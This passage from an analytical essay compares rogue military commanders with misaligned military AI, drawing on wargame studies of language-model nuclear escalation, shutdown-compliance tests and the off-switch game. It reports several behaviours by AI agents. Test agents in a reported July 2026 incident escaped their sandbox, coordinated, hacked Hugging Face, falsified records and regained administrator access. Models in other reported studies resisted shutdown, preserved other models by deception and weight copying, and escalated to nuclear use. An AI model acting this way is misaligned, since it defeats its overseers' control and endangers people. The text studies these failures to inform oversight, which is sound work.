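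Splitting a force between suppliers helps contain a failure even when their models' faults are partly correlated. Suppose each developer's model has a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes every copy attack. With one supplier, all 100 units attack in 1 percent of crises. With two suppliers equipping 50 units each and a correlation of 0.4 between their faults, all 100 attack in about 0.4 percent of crises, and only half the force attacks in another 1.2 percent. The average is still one attacking unit per crisis. The chance of some unauthorized attack rises from 1 percent to 1.6 percent, and a rival under attack may not care that only 50 units took part. A government that expects to need loyal forces against disloyal ones should still use two suppliers.

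Buying two models is therefore worthwhile, but armed forces should also pay to measure how often the two fail together. They need to run both models on the same realistic problems and count the shared failures, because separate scores for each model don't show how many failures overlap. The cost is no obstacle, since Chen's reported experiments, including the runs on 67 models, came to about $270.

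## Norms that rogue officers shared with their opponents

A rogue officer disobeyed his own government, but he usually had a good deal in common with the officers on the other side. He was afraid of dying, and he had a career to lose and a family and country that a wider war might destroy. He and his opponents had learned much the same code, including what a white flag and a ceasefire meant. These shared fears and norms made him easier to predict. In 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a single U-2 reconnaissance plane, but nobody used the nuclear warheads that Soviet forces also had on the island.

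### How enemies agree on limits without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling (1957), in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, asked people in Connecticut where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had arranged nothing and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked as well, but people chose the station because they thought the other person would expect them to go there.

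Schelling thought that enemies who want to keep a war limited find it hard to negotiate, so they settle on limits that stand out to both sides, such as a river, a border or a type of weapon. Everyone can recognize a limit of "no gas", whereas "a little gas, against soldiers only" leaves each side guessing how much the other will tolerate, and where. *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, in Military Strategy Magazine, explains that Schelling regarded the fighting itself as a bargaining process, in which the two sides reach a bargain when one of them concedes enough.

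The Korean War had several limits of this kind. According to an account quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, the Americans did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons, while their enemies did not attack American ships at sea, bases in Japan or the port of Pusan. In November 1950 Washington let MacArthur bomb the bridges over the Yalu, but only the Korean ends, a limit that pilots found maddening but nobody could mistake.

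A rogue officer and his opponent both recognized certain lines, such as a river, as natural places to stop. The opponent could therefore guess that the officer would stop at the river rather than 20 miles past it, and that if he crossed it, he meant something by it. This guess was reliable only if the officer wanted to stop. In 1931, Chinese leaders told their troops not to resist at Mukden, partly because they hoped to keep the incident small, but the Japanese officers who had plotted it wanted all of Manchuria and went on to take it.

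### Petrov and Arkhipov

The independence that lets an officer attack without orders also lets him hold back when others might not. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when its satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had been far from sure, but he distrusted the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

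The false alarm is well documented, and a retired Soviet general described it publicly in the 1990s. Petrov's importance is disputed. He had no launch authority, and Russia's mission to the United Nations later insisted that no one would have decided on nuclear war from a single source of data. A wrong report from him would have put more pressure on leaders who had only minutes to decide, but nobody can show that they would have acted on it.

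The evidence about Vasili Arkhipov is thinner. On October 27, 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, recalled decades later that the captain, exhausted and out of touch with Moscow, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Arkhipov, a senior officer traveling on the submarine, helped calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain gave such an order. Arkhipov himself said the most dangerous moment came later, after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft fired near it. The popular story, in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone said no, goes beyond the evidence.

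Neither man was a rogue commander. Petrov's case is more useful for thinking about machines. He doubted his instruments because the attack they showed did not match his idea of what an American attack would look like.

### What a machine has instead

A drone with terminal guidance has none of these restraints. It does not fear death, and it will fly into a soldier with his hands up unless someone has trained it to recognize surrender. Its opponents can still predict its behavior from how it was engineered, but not from shared norms.

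Whether language models share these norms is less clear. They have no country or career, and losing one copy does not harm the others, although the blackmail experiments suggest that some models will act to avoid replacement. But their training text includes a lot about ceasefires, surrender and the Cuban missile crisis, so they have certainly learned the norms. They may not follow them, however, and most of the evidence on this comes from wargames.

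In one of the first such experiments, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had a single model play eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The nations could choose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each of five models played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. One of that model's explanations read, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues suspected that the models were biased because scholars write more about how conflicts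 escalate than about how they subside.

Most such studies have no human players to compare with. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams in 80 games per configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon handle targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, though such traits would probably change how a real committee acted.

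### Nuclear crises in 2026

Those models are long obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Kenneth Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have also since been replaced by newer models. Two models at a time led rival nuclear powers, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

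| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. To represent accidents and unauthorized acts, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible was told about the change. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen a less severe nuclear action. Models that had such accidents sometimes tried to use the appearance of recklessness to their advantage.

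Eight of the steps on the ladder were concessions of the kind that Schelling's bargains depend on. The models sometimes fought less hard, but none ever took one of these steps. They also recognized the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as special, but crossed it anyway. They mostly kept to a higher limit, between tactical strikes and all-out war. A rival who expected them to refrain from using nuclear weapons, as governments have since 1945, would have been wrong.

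The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one.

Models look far more restrained when they answer a single question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight American and Chinese models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8 to 23 percent of the time, and chose to use them less than 2 percent of the time. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether experts would have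 been more consistent.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. Each model played 30 times per condition. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when its side was already certain to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when victory was already certain, but in none of those runs when the prompt was in Japanese.

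GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It almost never used nuclear weapons in the first kind of test and almost always did in the second. In Payne's games, its choice depended on whether there was a deadline. An officer's conduct also varies with circumstances, but his opponents would expect him to recognize the gravity of a nuclear strike in any situation.

Small changes can also make models more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version of the Rivera game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging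 for careful users, but it suggests that a careless prompt of similar length could presumably do comparable harm.

### What a game can show about a real system

A wargame can prove that a model is capable of a bad decision and isolate what makes that decision more likely, such as a deadline or a change of language, but it cannot measure how often a fielded system would attack. That system would have its own instructions, data and tools, and usually much less authority than a simulated president. It might also behave differently in a wargame if it took the game for a test. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames are useful for stress-testing models but cannot establish that they are safe for real decisions. The causes of escalation also remain unclear. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players, and answer the question in their title, *Where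 Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with "We Don't Know."

These experiments also provide little evidence about insubordination. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, so the models that launched were following instructions and those that held back were disobeying. When a launch was the only way to win, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of English runs but only 43 percent of Japanese ones. In one Japanese run, it reasoned that "A nation that chooses genocide to win is not qualified for victory". This is about as close as a language model has come to the Arkhipov of legend, and a government that trained its systems to obey more strictly would probably lose this restraint.

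### Can threats deter the system itself?

Deterring an officer is simple in principle, because he has a life and a career that others can threaten. A threat can deter a machine only if the machine detects it, connects it with its own conduct, values something the threat endangers and can change course. The agent that ran past the coin would not detect the threat.

Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt, in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), that deterrence would make sense against a powerful AI outside human control. They argue that once such a system could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal liability and perhaps even physical force might lose their effect. A misaligned targeting system on an army's own servers is much more exposed than the escaped system they have in mind.

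Deterrence can work without fear. A system that aims only to win battles has a reason to hold back if it expects to lose the battle by attacking. But it is hard for a rival to know the system's aim. Kennedy could safely assume that Soviet leaders wanted Moscow to survive. A misaligned system's own government has mistaken its aim, and a rival is unlikely to know better. Threatening to destroy one data center may not deter a system with copies elsewhere. If a system does value its own survival, the threat could provoke it. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which the model Grok preferred war to being switched off.

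Threats worked poorly in Payne's games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, and after tactical nuclear use or worse, only 18 percent. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would carry them out. Players that backed down lost territory, so the rules again partly explain the result. But the models interpreted the threats correctly and usually responded by escalating. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is another reason to avoid ultimatums, although those deadlines came from the scenario rather than the opponent. A government facing a misaligned system would do better to threaten the people who can stop the system.

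### When both sides use similar systems

A defender of military AI could reply that models have learned human norms from human writing, and that rival models may have more in common than rival officers did. American and Chinese models learn from much of the same text, while American and Soviet officers read different books in different languages. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

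The first part of this argument has good evidence behind it. Nothing in Touchent's prompt mentioned morality, yet Claude Sonnet used moral language in 43 percent of its English runs where victory was certain, and in 80 percent of the Japanese ones. It launched in 8 percent of the English runs with moral language and 65 percent of those without it. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have shaped the model's associations. But five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, so either some models lack these norms or the norms do not always determine what a model does.

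Rival models give similar advice on some questions. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all eight models nearly always advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons. They were least alike on escalation, the subject that matters most in a crisis, where 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. The differences did not follow country of origin, since the most and the least escalatory models were both Chinese.

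If two opposing military AI systems interpret events in similar ways, that similarity could calm a crisis. Each could expect the other to stop at the lines they both recognize, much as two strangers who can't communicate can still find each other at Grand Central. But the similarity could also make both systems fail at once. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes how each side may attack only because it fears that the other is about to. Two systems that read the same ambiguous radar track as a threat could both attack for this reason.

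Suppose each side's system does not attack in nine crises out of ten, and neither reacts to the other. If their failures are independent, neither attacks in 81 percent of crises, one attacks in 18 percent and both attack in 1 percent. If the systems always fail together, neither attacks in 90 percent and both attack in 10 percent. Failing together makes peace more likely, but it also makes mutual attack, the worst outcome, more likely. It also eliminates the crises in which only one side attacks and the other is still calm enough to ask what happened.

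In Payne's games, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Payne attributes the speed to each side treating the other's threats as credible, which made both more likely to escalate. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed, so these results are examples and don't show how often either outcome would occur.

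Even copies of the same model may behave differently on opposite sides. Fitoussi gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same scenario from both sides of a confrontation between the United States and China. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck first or otherwise when playing China. This was a small test for a blog, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same national bias. Copies can also behave differently when the scenario is in another language. In Touchent's scenario where victory was certain, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of English runs, 13 percent of Japanese runs, and all French and Portuguese runs.

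Governments can at least study this in advance. No army could borrow its rival's officers for an exercise, but Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run those models against an American one in thousands of war games. The fielded versions will differ, perhaps a great deal, but the games could still show which limits both models recognize and which circumstances make them attack together.

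## Relieving a commander and switching off a system

An officer's power consists mostly of other people's obedience, so a government can remove it with a written order. The order ends his authority and names a successor, and his superior sends copies to the officer's staff and subordinate commanders. They then take orders from the successor instead, as the forces in Korea did when Truman replaced MacArthur with General Matthew Ridgway. The troops, weapons and radio networks stay where they are. The relieved officer may object, but the procedure does not depend on his cooperation.

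An order relieving a commander works only if the people around him accept it. If his subordinates prefer him to his successor, the order has no effect, and in 1931 Tokyo could not count on the officers around the Mukden plotters to obey one. An AI system usually has no subordinates who could refuse the change. Its operators can revoke its access to weapons and data, or stop the computers it runs on, whether or not anyone still recognizes its authority.

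The operators may face three other obstacles. The system may resist shutdown. The force may depend on it so heavily that switching it off exposes the country to attack. The replacement may be a copy or a closely related system with the same fault.

### Why officers obey

In *Armed Servants*, Feaver (2005) treats civilian leaders and officers much as economists treat employers and employees. Leaders delegate work they cannot fully watch to people who may want something different. In this agency theory, officers deciding whether to obey weigh the chance that civilians will catch and punish them if they don't. Feaver argues that military professionalism alone does not secure civilian authority. He is responding to Samuel Huntington, who had more faith in professionalism and whose 1957 book *The Soldier and the State* long dominated the subject.

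Suppose an officer would gain b by disobeying, expects civilians to catch and punish him with probability p, and would lose C if they did. In this simplified version of the theory, he obeys when pC is greater than b. If b is 10 and C is 50, he obeys only if he thinks p is above 20 percent. The Mukden plotters had good reason to think p was close to zero.

Much of how a state controls its commanders carries over to AI. Training takes the place of military schools and promotion boards, since it largely determines how far a system's aims depart from the state's. Operators can monitor a system more closely than any officer would tolerate, logging every action it takes and, with many current models, reading the reasoning it writes out before acting. They can withdraw its authority by changing its access rights or stopping the program.

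Punishment has no clear counterpart in AI systems. Low scores in training discourage conduct by changing the system itself, whereas one court-martial can deter officers who were not involved. A fielded model may lose nothing it values when its operators withdraw it. In that case C is zero and monitoring cannot deter the model, although operators can still stop the misconduct they catch. If a model acts to keep itself running, the threat of withdrawal may deter it but also gives it a reason to hide its conduct.

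### The off-switch game

A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death, because whatever its aim, it usually cannot achieve it once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would still leave its off switch alone.

In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. Only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only when U is not negative. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so on average it never does worse than acting at once or shutting down.

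Suppose a robot's plan has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Waiting for a human to decide whether to switch the robot off is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human vetoes the plan when it is bad. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than 4 only if e is below about 36 percent. If the robot is certain that the plan is good, it expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from waiting, so even a small chance of human error is a reason to bypass the off switch.

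In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is assumed to want what the human wants, to be unsure what that is and to expect the human to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A tired general with two minutes to decide and half the sensor data may also choose badly. And a misaligned system, by definition, does not want what its state wants. The game helps engineers design a system that defers, but it gives no reason to expect deference from one that has already learned the wrong aim.

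*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a perfectly helpful machine may do best by not asking. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a computer that runs either an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. Code for the new system crashes the old one, while code for the old system merely fails on the new one.

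If the assistant always asks, a human with the old system has to refuse because the code might crash it, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. A targeting system with radar data that its commander has not seen could likewise get better results by sometimes acting without asking. Showing the commander everything would remove that advantage, but Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human only some of the missing information can make the machine defer less.

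In both games, asking also has no downside. In combat, waiting for an answer may mean losing the target or the battery that is trying to hit it, which strengthens the case for acting alone.

### How often models ignore an order to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 63,000 orders to stop partway through computing work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that an order came from their operator. They failed to stop in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 percent in recorded conversations with real developers.

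The results behind these averages differ widely. The table covers the command-line tasks, including earlier runs with unsigned orders. The last column shows runs in which the researchers planted a fake order in a file or query result, so the right response was to carry on.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
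| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An army needs a model that stops when its own operator orders it to, but not when an enemy does. When orders carried no signature, Gemini nearly always obeyed its operator, but it also usually obeyed a forged order, which an enemy could use to switch off a rival's weapons with a line of text. Armed forces have long authenticated their orders for this reason. Six of the seven models stopped more reliably on these tasks when they could verify the order, though the instructions that came with the signature check may have helped too.

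Some models verified an order to stop and then ignored it. In the developers' conversations, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed the signature. These cases were a little under 1 percent of all responses there. The models gave rather ordinary reasons, such as putting the task first or handing in work that was nearly finished. Kimi treated a warning that its budget was almost gone as a reason to hurry, even though the warning included an order to stop. On the programming tasks, about half of the disobedient responses gave no reason, and most went on issuing commands. A monitor that looked only for open refusals would have missed these responses.

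The wording of the order also affected compliance, which was highest when models were told that the people who had requested the work had cancelled it. Qwen ignored a plain request to stop in 18 percent of the developers' conversations, the setting closest to ordinary use.

These tests measure how often a model stops when asked, but not whether its operators could cut its power or network access if it refused, which is closer to relieving an officer of command. To keep running despite this, a system would have to interfere with its own shutdown or get a copy of itself out of its operators' reach.

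Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven took steps to preserve the other model, and the researchers observed behavior that included deception, disabling the shutdown and copying weights elsewhere. The experiment concerned how models act toward other models, which matters if a government plans to have one AI switch off another.

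A copy of the system outside its operators' control is harder to deal with than a refusal because, as CNAS notes, the operators lose most of their means of changing it or shutting it down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to remove. It expected that to change considerably within months.

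### How OpenAI shut down a model in July 2026

The best-documented shutdown of misbehaving AI agents followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with many of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but starting on July 8 they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

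The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on their message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their instructions and took part anyway, while others refused.

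OpenAI owned the computers and the model, and had every right to switch them off. It still needed several attempts:

- On June 27, staff following up an alert found agents misusing an internal software service. They advised that stopping the test was not necessary.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI took the service offline. The rebuild erased an earlier message board, but by July 8 agents had made a new one.
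- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. The next day it connected its agents to the attack and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created.
- By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked away its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.
- On July 29, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had still been running at a low level.

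Shutting down the agents that did the damage would not have been enough. OpenAI found that on July 19 a different internal model had come across material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An officer who loses his command also loses his keys and codes, but someone shutting down an AI agent must first find out which keys and codes it has acquired.

Feaver's theory fits parts of the agents' conduct well. They expected an automated grader to check how they had found their answers and to disqualify cheats, though it made no such check. Expecting punishment led many to look for ways to falsify their records instead of working honestly. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. Agents that believed they had already spoiled their chances had little to lose, and other agents sought them out and pressed them to run experiments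 that might wreck their own runs but would give the group information. An officer who already faces a court-martial is also hard to deter, but he is seldom in touch with hundreds of others in the same position.

Nothing in these accounts suggests the agents tried to stay switched on, and ending their runs evidently helped. Many runs stopped early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended, and the agents had also found little of use. In a separate case, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it left its sandbox (an isolated computer for testing) and posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub.

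### When a force cannot do without the system

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working toward fully automatic shutdown in serious cases. The pause rule is sensible for experiments, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but a false alarm is far more dangerous for an army that halts its air defenses in front of a rival.

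Whether to switch off a suspect system depends on the probability q that it is misaligned, the harm H it will do if it is misaligned and keeps running, and the loss V from being without it while facing a rival. The expected harm from leaving it on is qH. Switching it off incurs the loss V whether or not the suspicion was correct. Switching it off is therefore better when qH is greater than V, that is, when q is greater than V/H.

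Suppose H is 100. A government loses little by relieving one officer, because a successor takes over an intact force, so let V be 1. Relieving him is then worthwhile if the chance that he will go rogue exceeds 1 percent. Halting a whole force that runs on AI might mean a loss of 20, and would be worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment exceeded 20 percent. On these numbers, a government that saw a 10 percent chance that its system was misaligned would be right to leave it running, although it would dismiss a general if it saw a chance of just over 1 percent that he would go rogue.

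A whole misaligned force could presumably do more harm than one officer, so setting H at 100 in both cases probably understates the harm from the AI. If H were 1,000 for the AI, the threshold for halting it would fall to 2 percent. V also changes, because a stand-down in peacetime might mean a loss of 2 rather than 20. With H at 100, a peacetime halt would then be justified above 2 percent. Evidence of a 5 percent chance of misalignment would therefore justify a halt in peacetime but not in a crisis, so testers need to report worrying findings before a crisis begins.

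Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest several ways smaller wars could make a system harder to give up. Time pressure may lead governments to field less aligned systems if safety measures reduce speed or capability. As a long war wears down institutions, AI may take over work people used to do. A failure can also be harder to trace and stop when several systems interact. Kempkey and colleagues consider this the most speculative part of their study, and note that AI could instead support human decisions and improve monitoring.

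Estimating q is probably harder than estimating V, since a model's operators may have only a few odd transcripts and an argument about what they mean. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Waiting for better evidence can therefore be risky too.

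Governments can reduce V by keeping a substitute ready. Hugging Face needed one during the July attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards on one lab's model had hindered Hugging Face's response team, which turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A private company can switch models during an emergency, but the Pentagon would presumably have to choose its substitute beforehand, and it probably would not choose Z.ai's model.

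### When the replacement has the same fault

Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur, had views of his own. The quickest replacement for an AI system, however, is another version of the same model, because it works with the same software and its users need no new training. If that version has the same fault, the government will have paid for a replacement without fixing the problem.

Let s be the probability that the replacement is misaligned, given that the original is. For simplicity, assume the replacement is safe whenever the original is. Switching then prevents an average harm of q(1 − s)H, so it is worthwhile when q is greater than V/[(1 − s)H]. In the table, H is again 100, and the values of V and s are only illustrative.

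| Change | V | s | Pays when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve one officer | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Halt the whole AI force | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Switch the force to an unrelated model | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Switch it to a related model | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Switch it to a near copy | 1 | 0.95 | 20% |

On these numbers, replacing a model with a near copy takes as much suspicion to justify as halting the whole force. The loss from the replacement is only a twentieth as large, but the copy will usually have the same fault. Switching to an unrelated model involves a greater loss than switching to a near copy, but it is justified at a quarter of the level of suspicion. When OpenAI stopped work on its research model, it also stopped the models derived from that model.

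A fault in one model can also reach later ones. CNAS points out that AI systems increasingly help build their successors by writing training data and code and evaluating the results. A misaligned system in that role could pass on its tendencies or overlook them in the next model. A general who chose his successor, wrote the textbooks and marked the exams would have similar opportunities, though the officers he trained might still disagree with him.

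### Why software may be easier to remove

Switching off an AI system is probably easier than dismissing a popular general, because software has no regional power base, friends in the legislature or public following. Dismissing MacArthur did Truman serious political damage, while a minister who retires a targeting program might not make the news.

Software can acquire a following, though. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers within days, after users complained. Officers who have planned every operation with one system for two years may also resist switching it off, and so may the company that sells it. The agents in the July attack formed something like a faction. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

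Operators can also restore an earlier version of a model, whereas Truman could not return MacArthur to how he was in 1945. This is an advantage when the fault is new. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, OpenAI found that improper probing of its systems and unauthorized messages between agents became more common as training went on. A version saved early in that run would probably have been safer.

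Earlier versions are not always safer. CNAS describes OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as particularly prone to reward hacking, and notes that later models from both companies misbehaved less often. An air force that restored one of those older models would also restore its faults. It would still have to deal with any accounts or altered files the newer model had left behind. Armed forces that want this option need to test the old version against the suspected fault, keep it ready to run with current data, and have staff practice the switch, preferably in a quiet month when V is low.

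## How much time is left to notice and stop an unauthorized attack

A government that is willing to switch a system off still has to do so before the attack has done most of its damage. Stopping an unauthorized attack takes five steps. Someone has to detect the attack, recognize that nobody in authority ordered it, decide to stop it and transmit the halt, and the halt then has to take effect. If the system attacks at a steady rate r, the number of attacks before it stops is roughly

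r × (time to detect + recognize + decide + transmit + take effect)

Armies used to move slowly enough that long delays were tolerable. In Korea, Washington had about four weeks between the first Chinese attacks and MacArthur's advance toward the Yalu.

An AI system raises the rate r, but it can also shorten some of the delays. Software can log every action as it happens, and one message can halt every copy that is still connected. If the rate rose tenfold and the total delay fell to a tenth, the damage would be the same. But people still do most of the recognizing and deciding, and they can be slow at both. In July, OpenAI took nine days to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

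Suppose a military staff does far better and needs half an hour to stop the attack: 2 minutes to detect it, 15 to recognize it as unauthorized, 8 to decide what to do, 2 to transmit the halt and 3 for the halt to take effect. The damage done in that time depends on r.

### Targeting rates in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, gives an idea of how fast a modern force can work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM) used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reported more than 13,000 targets struck by April 6, the 38th day. GZERO Media (2026) reported that adding language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about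 1,000 a day to 5,000. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

People commanded this campaign and ordered its strikes, so the figures are useful only as a measure of its tempo, not as evidence of misaligned AI.

| Tempo | Targets per hour | Targets in half an hour | Average gap between targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days | 14 | 7 | 4 minutes |
| First 24 hours | 42 | 21 | 86 seconds |
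| Maven's reported capacity, 5,000 a day | 208 | 104 | 17 seconds |
| Goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 1,000 | 500 | 3.6 seconds |

The last two rows count targets processed or decisions made, not strikes. Even the first-day total may be due less to software than it seems. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Maven, said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that it "doesn't have to be because of AI".

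Cutting the time needed to recognize an unauthorized attack from 15 minutes to 5 would spare 7 targets at the first-day rate and 35 at 5,000 a day. Making transmission instantaneous would spare only 1 target at the first-day rate and 7 at the higher one. A record that matches every launch with an order would therefore probably help more than a faster network. It would not help much against a misaligned system that picks its targets under a broad standing order, because every launch would match that order.

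An unauthorized attack would be conspicuous in peacetime, but it is especially hard to recognize in the middle of a war, when 21 unordered strikes among 1,000 ordered ones look like the rest. On the first day of the campaign against Iran, American forces hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data was the likely cause, and nothing suggests that an AI system defied anyone. Still, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that it took an investigation to determine that the United States was responsible.

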